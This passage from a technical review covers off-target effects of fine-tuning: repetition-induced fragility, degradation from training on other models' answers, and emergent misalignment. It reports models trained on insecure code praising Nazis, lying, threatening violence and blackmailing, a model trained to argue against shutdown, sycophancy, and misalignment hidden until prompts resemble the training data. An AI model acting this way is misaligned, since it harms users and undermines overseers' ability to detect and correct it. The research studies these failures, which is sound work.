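The model drilled on the same solutions lost more every time. But in the instruction stress test, the extra loss on the 9B model's own solutions ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted which runs would do worst. In the other test, the set of solutions with the smallest loss in the stress test had a larger loss than the original set. Sheikh therefore claims only the direction of the effect, not its size.

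The evidence from the two other models is weaker than the table suggests. Sheikh trained no fresh-solution versions of them, so those results can't separate the effect of repeating texts from the effect of using few problems. The 35B model also did badly on the instruction stress test without any mathematics training, falling from 96.0% to 48.1%. This was slightly below the drilled version's 50.8%, while the once-trained version kept 91.0%. Training on varied solutions therefore seems to have protected the model in this test, while training on repeated ones did not.

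The pattern was similar in an arithmetic game where the model searches for an expression that gives a target number. Two drilled models lost about 70 points in the answer-only stress test. A model trained with RL lost 3.4 points, and one trained on that model's answers, each used about once, lost 2.1. This comparison isolates the effect of repetition less well, because the drilled models were also trained on different prompts and had fewer answers per prompt.

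Sheikh registered 87 predictions, most with numerical thresholds, before running the relevant experiments. Twenty-four failed, at least in part, and three could not be judged. The central predictions held, including the drilled model's larger losses and the fresh-solution model's robustness in the repeat runs. Twelve of the failures concerned the arithmetic game, but some of the others limit the main claim. For example, Sheikh expected drilling on gpt-oss-120b's solutions to cause an extra loss of at least 10 points after 60 updates on instructions at the ordinary learning rate, but the extra loss was only 6.9 points.

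### Why the drilled adapter is fragile

Sheikh's proposed mechanism depends on how LoRA works. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product $UV$ of two smaller matrices. When an update changes them by $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$, the model's weights move by

$$(U+\Delta U)(V+\Delta V) - UV \approx U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$$

A change in one matrix therefore has a larger effect on the product when the other matrix is large. For example, suppose $U$ and $V$ are single numbers and an update adds 0.1 to each. The product rises by 0.21 if they start at $U = 1$ and $V = 1$, but by 0.31 if they start at $U = 2$ and $V = 1$. Adam, the method that computes the updates, makes steps of similar size whatever the size of the weights, so it doesn't compensate for this.

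Drilling roughly doubled the size of $U$ compared with the once-trained adapter. Sheikh guesses that identical texts push the weights in the same direction on every pass, while pushes from varied texts partly cancel. After five updates of the instruction stress test, the drilled model's weights had moved by 0.80% and the once-trained model's by 0.33%. Much of that difference was in the output layer, and excluding that layer lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7.

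Sheikh tested this by giving the drilled model a fresh adapter. Merging the product $UV$ into the model's ordinary weights and starting a new adapter with $U = 0$ made later updates almost equally large for the drilled and once-trained models. After the epoch of instructions, the drilled model scored 96.2%, slightly above where it had started. Sheikh had predicted an extra loss of at least 5 points, but it was about zero. These runs used different software, but the drilled model still lost 6.7 points in that software when it kept its old adapter, so the new adapter prevented the loss.

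A fresh adapter didn't remove the problem entirely. In the instruction stress test, the drilled model still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one, even though their updates were about the same size. So larger updates can't fully explain the problem. They also don't explain why some drilled models did so much worse than others, because the size of $U$ varied by only a few percent among them while their losses varied about fivefold.

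After drilling, a model may be more sensitive to changes in its weights. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a comparable effect after long pretraining. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models' weights, the models with more pretraining got worse by a larger amount. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studies how a small model loses its fine-tuning when pretraining resumes. The larger the share of fine-tuning data in the earlier mix, the more this forgetting depended on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports severe forgetting even when methods that limit the updates work as intended. These results make greater sensitivity plausible, but none shows that it explains Sheikh's remaining 9.4 points.

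### Bringing the reasoning back

The drilled model's low scores could mean it had lost the ability to solve the problems. After the answer-only stress test, about half of its forced responses stopped within 100 tokens, and 40% gave no answer in the required box. Sheikh first tried to make the model continue. Adding "Wait" when a response ended too early recovered 41% of the extra loss from the instruction stress test, but only 6.5% of that from the answer-only test. Preventing the model from ending its turn before it closed the reasoning block worked no better. By the criterion Sheikh had set in advance for the "Wait" test, this counted as lost ability.

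A little more training overturned that conclusion. Five updates on 160 correct solutions to other problems raised the drilled model's accuracy from 59.3% to 93.9% after the instruction stress test, and from 22.5% to 92.8% after the answer-only test. The same training barely changed the once-trained model. To check that the drilled model wasn't simply relearning mathematics, Sheikh also trained it on examples of reasoning about other subjects. Twenty updates on those brought its accuracy back to 94.0% and 92.3%, respectively.

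So later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it, much as Goedel-Prover had kept its ability to call functions. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. When Yin and colleagues told their tool-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given, its behaviour improved only slightly, but it may still have been able to recognise a missing tool.

Sheikh also prevented much of the damage by replaying some of the old data. When 2 of the 32 examples in each batch came from the repeated solutions, the extra loss after 60 updates on instructions fell from 13.1 points to 1.1. In the stress tests, the same amount of replay reduced the drilled model's loss by 89% and 46%.

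### What a normal score can miss

The model trained on repeated solutions was as accurate on new problems as models that had never repeated one, but the repetition had left it fragile. Although memorisation normally lowers accuracy on new problems, a normal score on them at the end of training doesn't rule out harm from repetition.

Other measurements can give some warning. Drilling made the untrained model's own solutions about 10% less probable per token, while the once-trained and fresh-solution runs left them almost unchanged. But this measure can raise a false alarm. Sheikh trained another model, without repetition, on solutions that favoured the untrained model's most likely choices. Its probabilities shifted about three-quarters as much as the drilled model's, yet it passed both stress tests. Testing after further training is more reliable but takes more compute.

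Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found a related problem when SFT was followed by RL on mathematics. Eight epochs of SFT gave better mathematics scores than two, but worse scores after RL. Eight epochs also involve four times as many updates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Some repetition helped in most of their experiments, where two epochs on half the examples gave better scores than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

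Sometimes the harm from repetition shows up immediately, but only on other tests. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on four business tasks for up to eight epochs. Scores on the trained tasks held steady or rose, but in one case the share of IFEval instructions the model followed fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. In a single extra run, keeping the learning rate high throughout made this decline worse, so repetition was probably not the only cause. Ruan and colleagues found a smaller drop when they added a neutral sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" to GSM8K problems. The model trained for ten epochs then scored 1.7 points below the one trained for three, although it had been slightly ahead on the original wording.

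### How far the finding applies

Sheikh's main experiments concern a skill the model already had, but another tested a skill it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. The drilled model learned much less, reaching 37.9% compared with 66.3% for the once-trained model and 58.1% for the fresh-solution one. After 60 updates on instructions, the fresh-solution model had lost the most, 19.4 points, and the drilled model the least, 11.3. Repetition mainly made the new skill harder to learn, and fresh solutions didn't make it last. This is only one artificial task, but it is a reason not to generalise from the main result.

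Nearly all the strong evidence also comes from continuing to train the same adapter. The s1 and LIMO recipes update all of a model's weights, and Sheikh didn't test whether repetition during that kind of training causes the same fragility. An experiment with a chat model, intended to be closer to those recipes, was uninformative because the epoch of instructions removed more than half of even the untrained model's accuracy.

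The finding doesn't transfer easily to invented tools either. Sheikh measured the loss of a trained skill during later training, whereas Yin and colleagues saw a harmful behaviour increase during the mathematics training itself. They also used RL, so their model wrote new answers on every pass over GSM8K, much as in the fresh-solution run. Repeated text is therefore an unlikely cause of the invented tools. Repetition could matter more for models trained with SFT on a small set of solutions, but Sheikh didn't test whether it affects tool use or abstention.

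## Training on another model's answers

Most of Sheikh's models learned from solutions they had written themselves, but developers often train a student model on answers from a different model, called the teacher. This can make the student worse at mathematics even when the answers are ordinary chat, so the off-target effect runs in the opposite direction from the one in the tool experiment.

### Chat answers that lower mathematics scores

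Researchers studied this effect, which they call degradation from off-model SFT, in May 2026. They trained LoRA adapters for student models on teacher models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, then tested each student on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The students included three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) followed up on this work in July in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*.

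Scores mostly held up on the instruction-following test IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, some students got much worse, though the drop varied a lot between pairs. With 200 questions, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be chance for a model that scores around 50%, so a small drop in a single pair is weak evidence that the student got worse.

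MMLU needs only a one-token answer, while the mathematics tests usually need long working. Scores fell most on the harder MATH-500 problems. This suggests that the training interfered with long reasoning. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

### Four explanations

Qwen models lost accuracy even when they learned from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so imitation of less able teachers cannot fully explain the losses. A line fitted to all the pairs predicted a substantial loss even when student and teacher were equally good. The predicted loss reached zero only when the teacher scored about 13 points higher than the student. Weak teachers may still increase the loss, since the Llama models, which are bad at mathematics, tended to cause the largest losses as teachers.

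The perplexity of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama 8B had higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that training on text to which the student assigns low probability changes its weights erratically.

De la Fuente and Conmy's results make it harder to rule out improbable text as a cause of harm. They trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude Opus, which lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from about 70% to 48%. When they excluded from the loss the 5% of tokens that Qwen gave the lowest probability, accuracy was 63%. Such tokens may do more harm in reasoning than in a list of numbers, which contains no reasoning for the model to imitate.

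The third explanation was that the training acts like random noise in the weights, which should make the model worse everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained students on examples with a label in the prompt. Half had a "mode A" label and an answer in the student's own style, and half had a "mode B" label and an answer by the teacher. When the researchers ran the mathematics tests with each label, students did worse only in mode B.

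Both modes use the same weights, so the student must have kept the ability to solve the problems but failed to use it in mode B. This is strong evidence about the mixed run, but weaker evidence about ordinary off-model training, because the mode A examples may have protected the ability. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of an adapter, both Qwen students they tested still kept their scores in mode A, but Llama 70B got worse in both modes.

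The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that the student picks up a style of reasoning it can't use well. For example, Qwen models normally lay out their working with headings and mathematical notation, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama 8B's answers. The main evidence is a recovery experiment. The researchers took students trained on Llama 8B's answers and briefly retrained them on chat answers that the same students had written before that training. This data was not relevant to the benchmarks, but training on it usually restored most or all of the lost performance.

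That result fits the style explanation, but training on a model's old answers could move it back towards its earlier state in many ways besides style. Some of the other tests are more specific:

- Starting a damaged Qwen model's response with some text from the undamaged model raised its scores much faster than the same text raised those of Llama models.
- Two Qwen3 models with a thinking mode lost less when they trained on the teacher's answers with thinking off and took the tests with it on. That training never touched their reasoning style.
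- Students that learned from their own answers written in the voice of a pirate lost little, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of that voice.

The researchers call each of these pieces of evidence weak by itself. In a further test, they put examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for evaluation, so that the student could link the style to the prompt instead of adopting it generally. This reduced the damage in some students but had less effect on Llama 70B and the smallest Qwen model.

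### Who writes the reasoning

De la Fuente and Conmy varied which model wrote the training answers while keeping their content similar. They trained Qwen3.5-4B either to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer, then GPT-4.1, Qwen3.5-4B itself or another model rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 73% on GPQA before training, 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, did no more harm than its own.

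This supports the idea that a teacher's similarity to the student matters more than its ability. But GPT-4.1's rewrites also taught the intended behaviour more strongly, so part of the difference could come from how much the student learned. The effect also didn't appear on every test. MMLU scores didn't differ clearly between writers, and MATH scores fell by about the same amount whoever wrote the reasoning. The mathematics losses in the May experiments may therefore depend on the students, the teachers or the chat data.

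Adding some of Qwen3-32B's own answers to the training data prevented most of the damage. With 2,956 of its answers to general instructions added to the 9,963 answers by Claude Opus, its GPQA accuracy averaged 69% over three runs. To check whether any general chat data would help, de la Fuente and Conmy replaced Qwen's answers with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions. Accuracy in a single run was 39%, compared with 72% with Qwen's own answers. The model trained on Sonnet's answers gave a readable final answer to only about half the questions, so failures to finish accounted for many of its errors.

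These results fit the finding in *RL's Razor* that SFT causes less forgetting when its examples stay close to what the model already does. *Weasel* (2026) also found that training web agents on another model's reasoning sometimes pushed their scores below those of the starting model. Its remedy is to keep the expert's actions and have the student write its own reasoning for them. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce the loss of general capabilities from SFT on specialised data.

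### Swapping answers and dropping prompts

A student can also pick up particular behaviours from its teacher. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Engels and Nanda traced some of these to their source. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model. In one run, they used the answers Olmo had learned from, which were written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In another, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the same prompts.

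The model trained on Gemini's answers often expressed doubt that the year was really 2026 when it summarised documents from that year, and it used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the same starting model was trained on the original Olmo answers to the same prompts, so the difference must come from the answers.

Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts responsible for the confusion about dates. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce the confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. But when they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the confusion remained. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

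Dropping examples tests whether the model still learns the behaviour from the rest of the data. Here it did, perhaps because the other answers contained milder signs of the same behaviour. Swapping in different answers to the same prompts tests whether they can override that influence. Dropping leaves the model with no examples of how to treat a date in 2026, while swapping gives it hundreds that treat such dates differently. The behaviour can therefore survive dropping even if the dropped examples contributed to it, and swapping can remove it even if they weren't the only cause.

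The blackmail result is less specific than the one about dates, because almost every swap Engels and Nanda tried affected the blackmail rate. Changing the answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised it. A third trait, expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended little on which model wrote the answers. Dropping examples often fails to change more ordinary behaviours too. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that it had little effect on most of the behaviours they studied in Olmo, such as the use of bold text.

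### Higher scores without the reasoning

Fine-tuning sometimes changes whether a model reasons at all. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. The example answers included an explanation but not the separate reasoning block that these models normally write first. The researchers counted reasoning as valid if the block was complete and not empty, even if the reasoning was incorrect.

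The results for Qwen3-8B depended on how the training text represented the missing reasoning. The model's standard format inserts an empty reasoning block, which the model learns to reproduce along with the answer. Twist and colleagues also tried leaving the block out, and keeping it but excluding it from the loss.

| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry accuracy (%) | Chemistry, valid reasoning (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K, valid reasoning (%) |
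|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| Empty block, included in the loss | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| No block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Empty block, excluded from the loss | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |

(Each test had 256 questions, and the scores after training are averages over two runs.)

In the standard run, accuracy on new chemistry questions nearly doubled while valid reasoning disappeared, so anyone checking only the chemistry score would have missed the problem. Memorisation doesn't explain the loss of reasoning, since the model improved on new questions. The drop on GSM8K came from a habit the model picked up from the format. The drop resembles over-specialisation, but the chemistry itself can't have caused it, because the other two runs used the same questions and answers and had no such drop.

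On GSM8K, the standard run was still right in 98.4% of the responses that contained valid reasoning. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons less often but no worse. The other responses complicate this interpretation. About 22% of all responses had an empty reasoning block, and 18% had reasoning that the model started but didn't finish, up from under 2% before training. If all the unfinished responses were wrong, the model must have solved over 90% of the problems where it skipped reasoning. Most of the lost accuracy would then come from unfinished reasoning rather than skipped reasoning.

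Nemotron-7B also lost all valid reasoning in chemistry but kept it on GSM8K. Olmo-3-7B didn't improve at chemistry, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 96.5% to 41.4%, mostly because it stopped before completing its reasoning. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5-mini to the training data kept Qwen's GSM8K accuracy at 96.7%, but Olmo's ended at 21.1%, lower than without it.

### Lost or suppressed?

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that low accuracy at a single point in training doesn't show whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it. Testing the model again after some further training can help tell the two apart.

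The idea goes back to a 2024 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly adds a "wrapper", which hides older abilities without removing them. They used synthetic tasks, so they knew which ability to look for inside the model. They looked for it by removing parts of the network and by training simple classifiers on its activations. They also warned that the safety behaviour developers add by fine-tuning may be a wrapper too, and that later training on an unrelated task could remove it.

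*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) measured how well a model could recover facts it seemed to have forgotten. The model learned one set of facts and then another, and its accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the first set and tested them on the other half. Even copies taken at the end of the second task scored 96%. Retraining on one half can't teach the facts in the other, so the model must have kept them.

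The off-model experiments used recovery data even further from the test. Sheikh did the same, restoring a model's mathematics with reasoning about other subjects. The less the recovery data could teach about the test, the stronger the evidence a recovery is that the ability was still there. But some of the ability may have been lost. After full-weight training, Llama 70B recovered only partly. In the olympiad test, allowing up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed the gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original but didn't close it. De la Fuente and Conmy found that their trained models were less accurate than the original on the questions they did finish. A failed recovery doesn't prove that the ability is gone, though, because RL on olympiad problems restored some of the damaged students much less reliably than their own chat answers did.

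A quick recovery is therefore good evidence against permanent forgetting, but not against overfitting in its other senses. It doesn't test for memorisation, and it is compatible with over-specialisation, because a model that has an ability but doesn't use it still does badly on other tasks. Harm from repetition can also be quick to reverse, as it was in Sheikh's drilled model.

Recovery training can also undo what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. De la Fuente and Conmy's training on Claude's answers cut the rate of harmful actions in simulated scenarios from over 40% to about 2%. When Qwen3-32B was then trained on its own general answers in one run, its GPQA accuracy returned to 71%, but its rate of harmful actions rose again to 41%. If similar training stopped a mathematics-trained model from inventing tools, its mathematics score would need checking, because a model that also lost its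 gains in mathematics might simply have returned to its original state. Keeping those gains would show that the two changes can be separated.

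## Insecure code, harmful answers and early stopping

Most of the training data described so far was harmless, such as mathematics solutions or everyday chat. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can have a much more alarming off-target effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on programming tasks where every example answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about things unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

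How often it happened depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions that the same team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide, because picking questions after seeing the answers inflates the rate.

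### What the control arms rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained two control arms, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and reuse.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the model learns to write | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A normal coding task | Flawed code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
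| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | No |

The model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning in general nor training on code is enough to cause the misalignment.

The educational arm keeps the flawed answers and changes only the requests, so learning to write flawed code can't be the whole cause either. Betley and colleagues suggested that context matters because writing flawed code for a security class doesn't imply bad intentions, but secretly adding a flaw to someone's program does. On this view, the model learns something like "harm the user without saying so" and applies it elsewhere, which would be transfer.

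The educational requests may have hidden some of the misalignment in GPT-4.1 rather than prevented it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational experiment with that model and added a note to the test questions saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes. With the note, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without it. The note alone doesn't explain the result, because the model trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. In GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

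Mixing in good data can hide misalignment in a similar way. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they told the model to write its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned with just 20% insecure code in the mixture. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data.

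### Replication in 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the fine-tuning on insecure and secure code with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. Their main test has 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception and power-seeking. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it by ending the friendship after training on secure code, and by threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

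Each model completed every sentence three times, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned). Schreiber and Goldstein define the effect as the misalignment of the insecure model minus that of the secure one. Since high scores mean good behaviour, this comes to

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{s}_{\text{insecure}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a model's average score. If the secure model averages 8 and the insecure model 5, the effect is 3 points. Subtracting the secure model's result removes whatever damage comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

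Each of the 12 open models was trained with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. The gaps were 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B. Three other models showed a significant effect with one seed.

The count of two affected models out of 12 is strict. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 points with the seed that didn't count, which is larger than either of Qwen3-235B's gaps but not statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the cut-off, with a gap of 0.99 points (p = 0.051). Some of the models classed as unaffected may therefore have had a real effect that the test was too noisy to detect.

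Both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a size threshold. Consistent with this, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in other large models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B). But a general threshold is hard to defend, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters using other harmful data. Size may matter mainly when the training data is a weak trigger, as insecure code seems to be.

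The GPT-4o results also help to rule out forgetting. The insecure model scored 63.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with 83.0% for the secure model. Yet it refused 98.1% of harmful requests on another test, compared with 99.0% for the secure model. If fine-tuning had erased the model's safety training, refusals should have fallen as well.

### Stopping before the damage

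Since misalignment might develop later than the coding skill, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for checkpoints that had the skill without the misalignment. They measured task progress by how insecure the model's code had become on new tasks:

$$\text{task progress} = 100 \times \frac{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{end}}}$$

Here $C$ is a security score, which falls as the model learns to write flawed code. If the score starts at 90 and ends at 10, the model has made 90% of its total progress when the score reaches 18.

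For each run that ended up misaligned, they defined the safe checkpoint as the last one where the insecure and secure models didn't differ significantly.

| Model and seed | Safe checkpoint (of 40 steps) | Task progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6 |
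| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 32 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 87.2 |

On average, the models had made 93% of their progress on the task by then. In five of the seven cases, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill. Misalignment began late relative to learning the task, but not always late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 was already misaligned by the checkpoint after step 8, a fifth of the way through.

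I'd be wary of the word "safe", though.

If a checkpoint passes, that means only that the test found no significant difference, and the test missed gaps of a point or more in some finished models. Working backwards through many checkpoints also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

In a tougher test, Schreiber and Goldstein used system prompts that told the models to be malicious or evil, or told them that they write insecure code. Under these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the secure version's 21% to 27%. Stopping early had mostly hidden the problem in this model. It worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45% of the time under the "evil" prompt, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for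 the secure one.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide the checkpoints needed for early stopping, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap between the insecure and secure models shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of the coding skill. This result comes from a single setting, and some misalignment remained.

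### Overtrained, or misaligned?

"Overtrained" in the title can't mean memorisation, because each model was trained on its 5,400 examples only once and also wrote flawed code on new tasks. Sheikh's drilled models, by contrast, were trained on the same texts about eight times.

The evidence fits overtraining better, in the sense of training that continues after the model has learned the target task. In most of the seven cases, misalignment appeared only when the coding skill had nearly levelled off. But the secure models trained for just as many steps on the same requests without showing the effect, so extra training isn't enough to cause it without harmful content. The two explanations that the title presents as alternatives are compatible, because the content determines whether misalignment can appear and the length of training helps determine when.

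The models may also not have finished learning. A security score stops changing once nearly all of a model's code is flawed, but further training can still make the flawed answers more probable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly kept rising as the loss on the harmful training data fell. So apparent damage after the task is learned could be further learning that the task score doesn't measure.

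Schreiber and Goldstein also measured truthfulness as a second off-target behaviour. TruthfulQA accuracy fell significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of them, stopping at an earlier checkpoint avoided the drop and kept an average of 99% of the trained skill. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost from the start. One of those models, Llama-3.1-70B, had made no measurable progress on the coding task at its last safe checkpoint. Overtraining can't explain its drop in truthfulness, because the drop began before the model had learned the task.

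### Reckless medical advice

The overtraining explanation fits the results from a second dataset least well. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned on the sentence test, including the 4-billion-parameter model. The last safe checkpoint was never later than step 4, and one model had no safe checkpoint. At these last safe checkpoints, the training loss had completed an average of 38.6% of its eventual fall, and no model had reached 90%.

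(The 38.6% isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, because one measures loss and the other measures skill on new tasks. A model might have learned most of the medical task by the time the loss had fallen by 39%.)

Part of the difference comes from the test, because several of its categories concern harm and human safety. A model that has learned to give patients dangerous advice will do badly on these without having generalised very far. Truthfulness is further from the training data, and it declined in only seven of the 12 models. Six of those seven had a safe checkpoint. By that point, the loss had completed 88% of its fall on average, and at least 90% in four of the six.

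The same training run can therefore look overtrained on one test and not on another. Transfer explains this more easily, because a learned habit should appear in similar situations first and in less similar ones later. Yin and colleagues' mathematics training run looks more like the medical case than the coding one, because invented tools became more common while accuracy on new problems was still rising.

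### Predicting one rate from another

If a habit spreads in this way, its strength in the trained domain should predict its strength elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice about cooking, cybersecurity and other subjects. They also studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

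Across many training settings, the two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the trained domain, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another domain, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% is as large on the new scale as a rise from 50% to about 85%.

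The table applies the formula with a slope of 0.77, which Mukherjee and colleagues measured for one model between medical advice and cybersecurity. The intercepts, −0.5 for a domain close to the training data and −2.5 for a distant one, are invented.

| Rate in the trained domain | Rate in the close domain | Rate in the distant domain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 69% | 7% |
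| 99% | 90% | 24% |

In the distant domain, the bad behaviour is rare until the model has almost finished learning, then more than triples over the last 9 points of the trained behaviour. In the close domain, it is common from early on. This resembles the difference between insecure code and medical advice, but without a separate phase of overtraining. It would also explain why stopping slightly early can help so much with code, because losing a few points of the trained behaviour removes most of the bad behaviour in the distant domain.

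This is only a possible explanation, because Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also found almost no correlation between task progress and alignment scores across checkpoints (0.07 on average). This is evidence against a close link, although an ordinary correlation could largely miss one that appears mainly near 100% task progress.

The line suggests that it is hard to keep the trained behaviour while avoiding its spread. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. These settings reduced unsafe advice elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour. Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning also made little difference to the slope.

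For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of domains. In the cybersecurity example, the slope was 0.60 instead of 0.77. With the invented intercept of −0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would then give unsafe cybersecurity advice 61% of the time instead of 69%. The benefit appears only once the model has learned the behaviour well. At a medical rate of 20%, the lower slope gives a cybersecurity rate of 16% instead of 13%. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the rates in all domains were about equal.

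The line is more reliable for some models than for others. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's rates from the other four, the line typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, one had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

### Why the general habit is easier to learn

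A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its data just as well by giving bad advice only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studies why such a model usually gives bad advice on other subjects too. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, this general solution is much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights, and a stable one still works if the weights shift slightly. "Give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers, but only about medicine", so learning it may require a smaller change in the weights.

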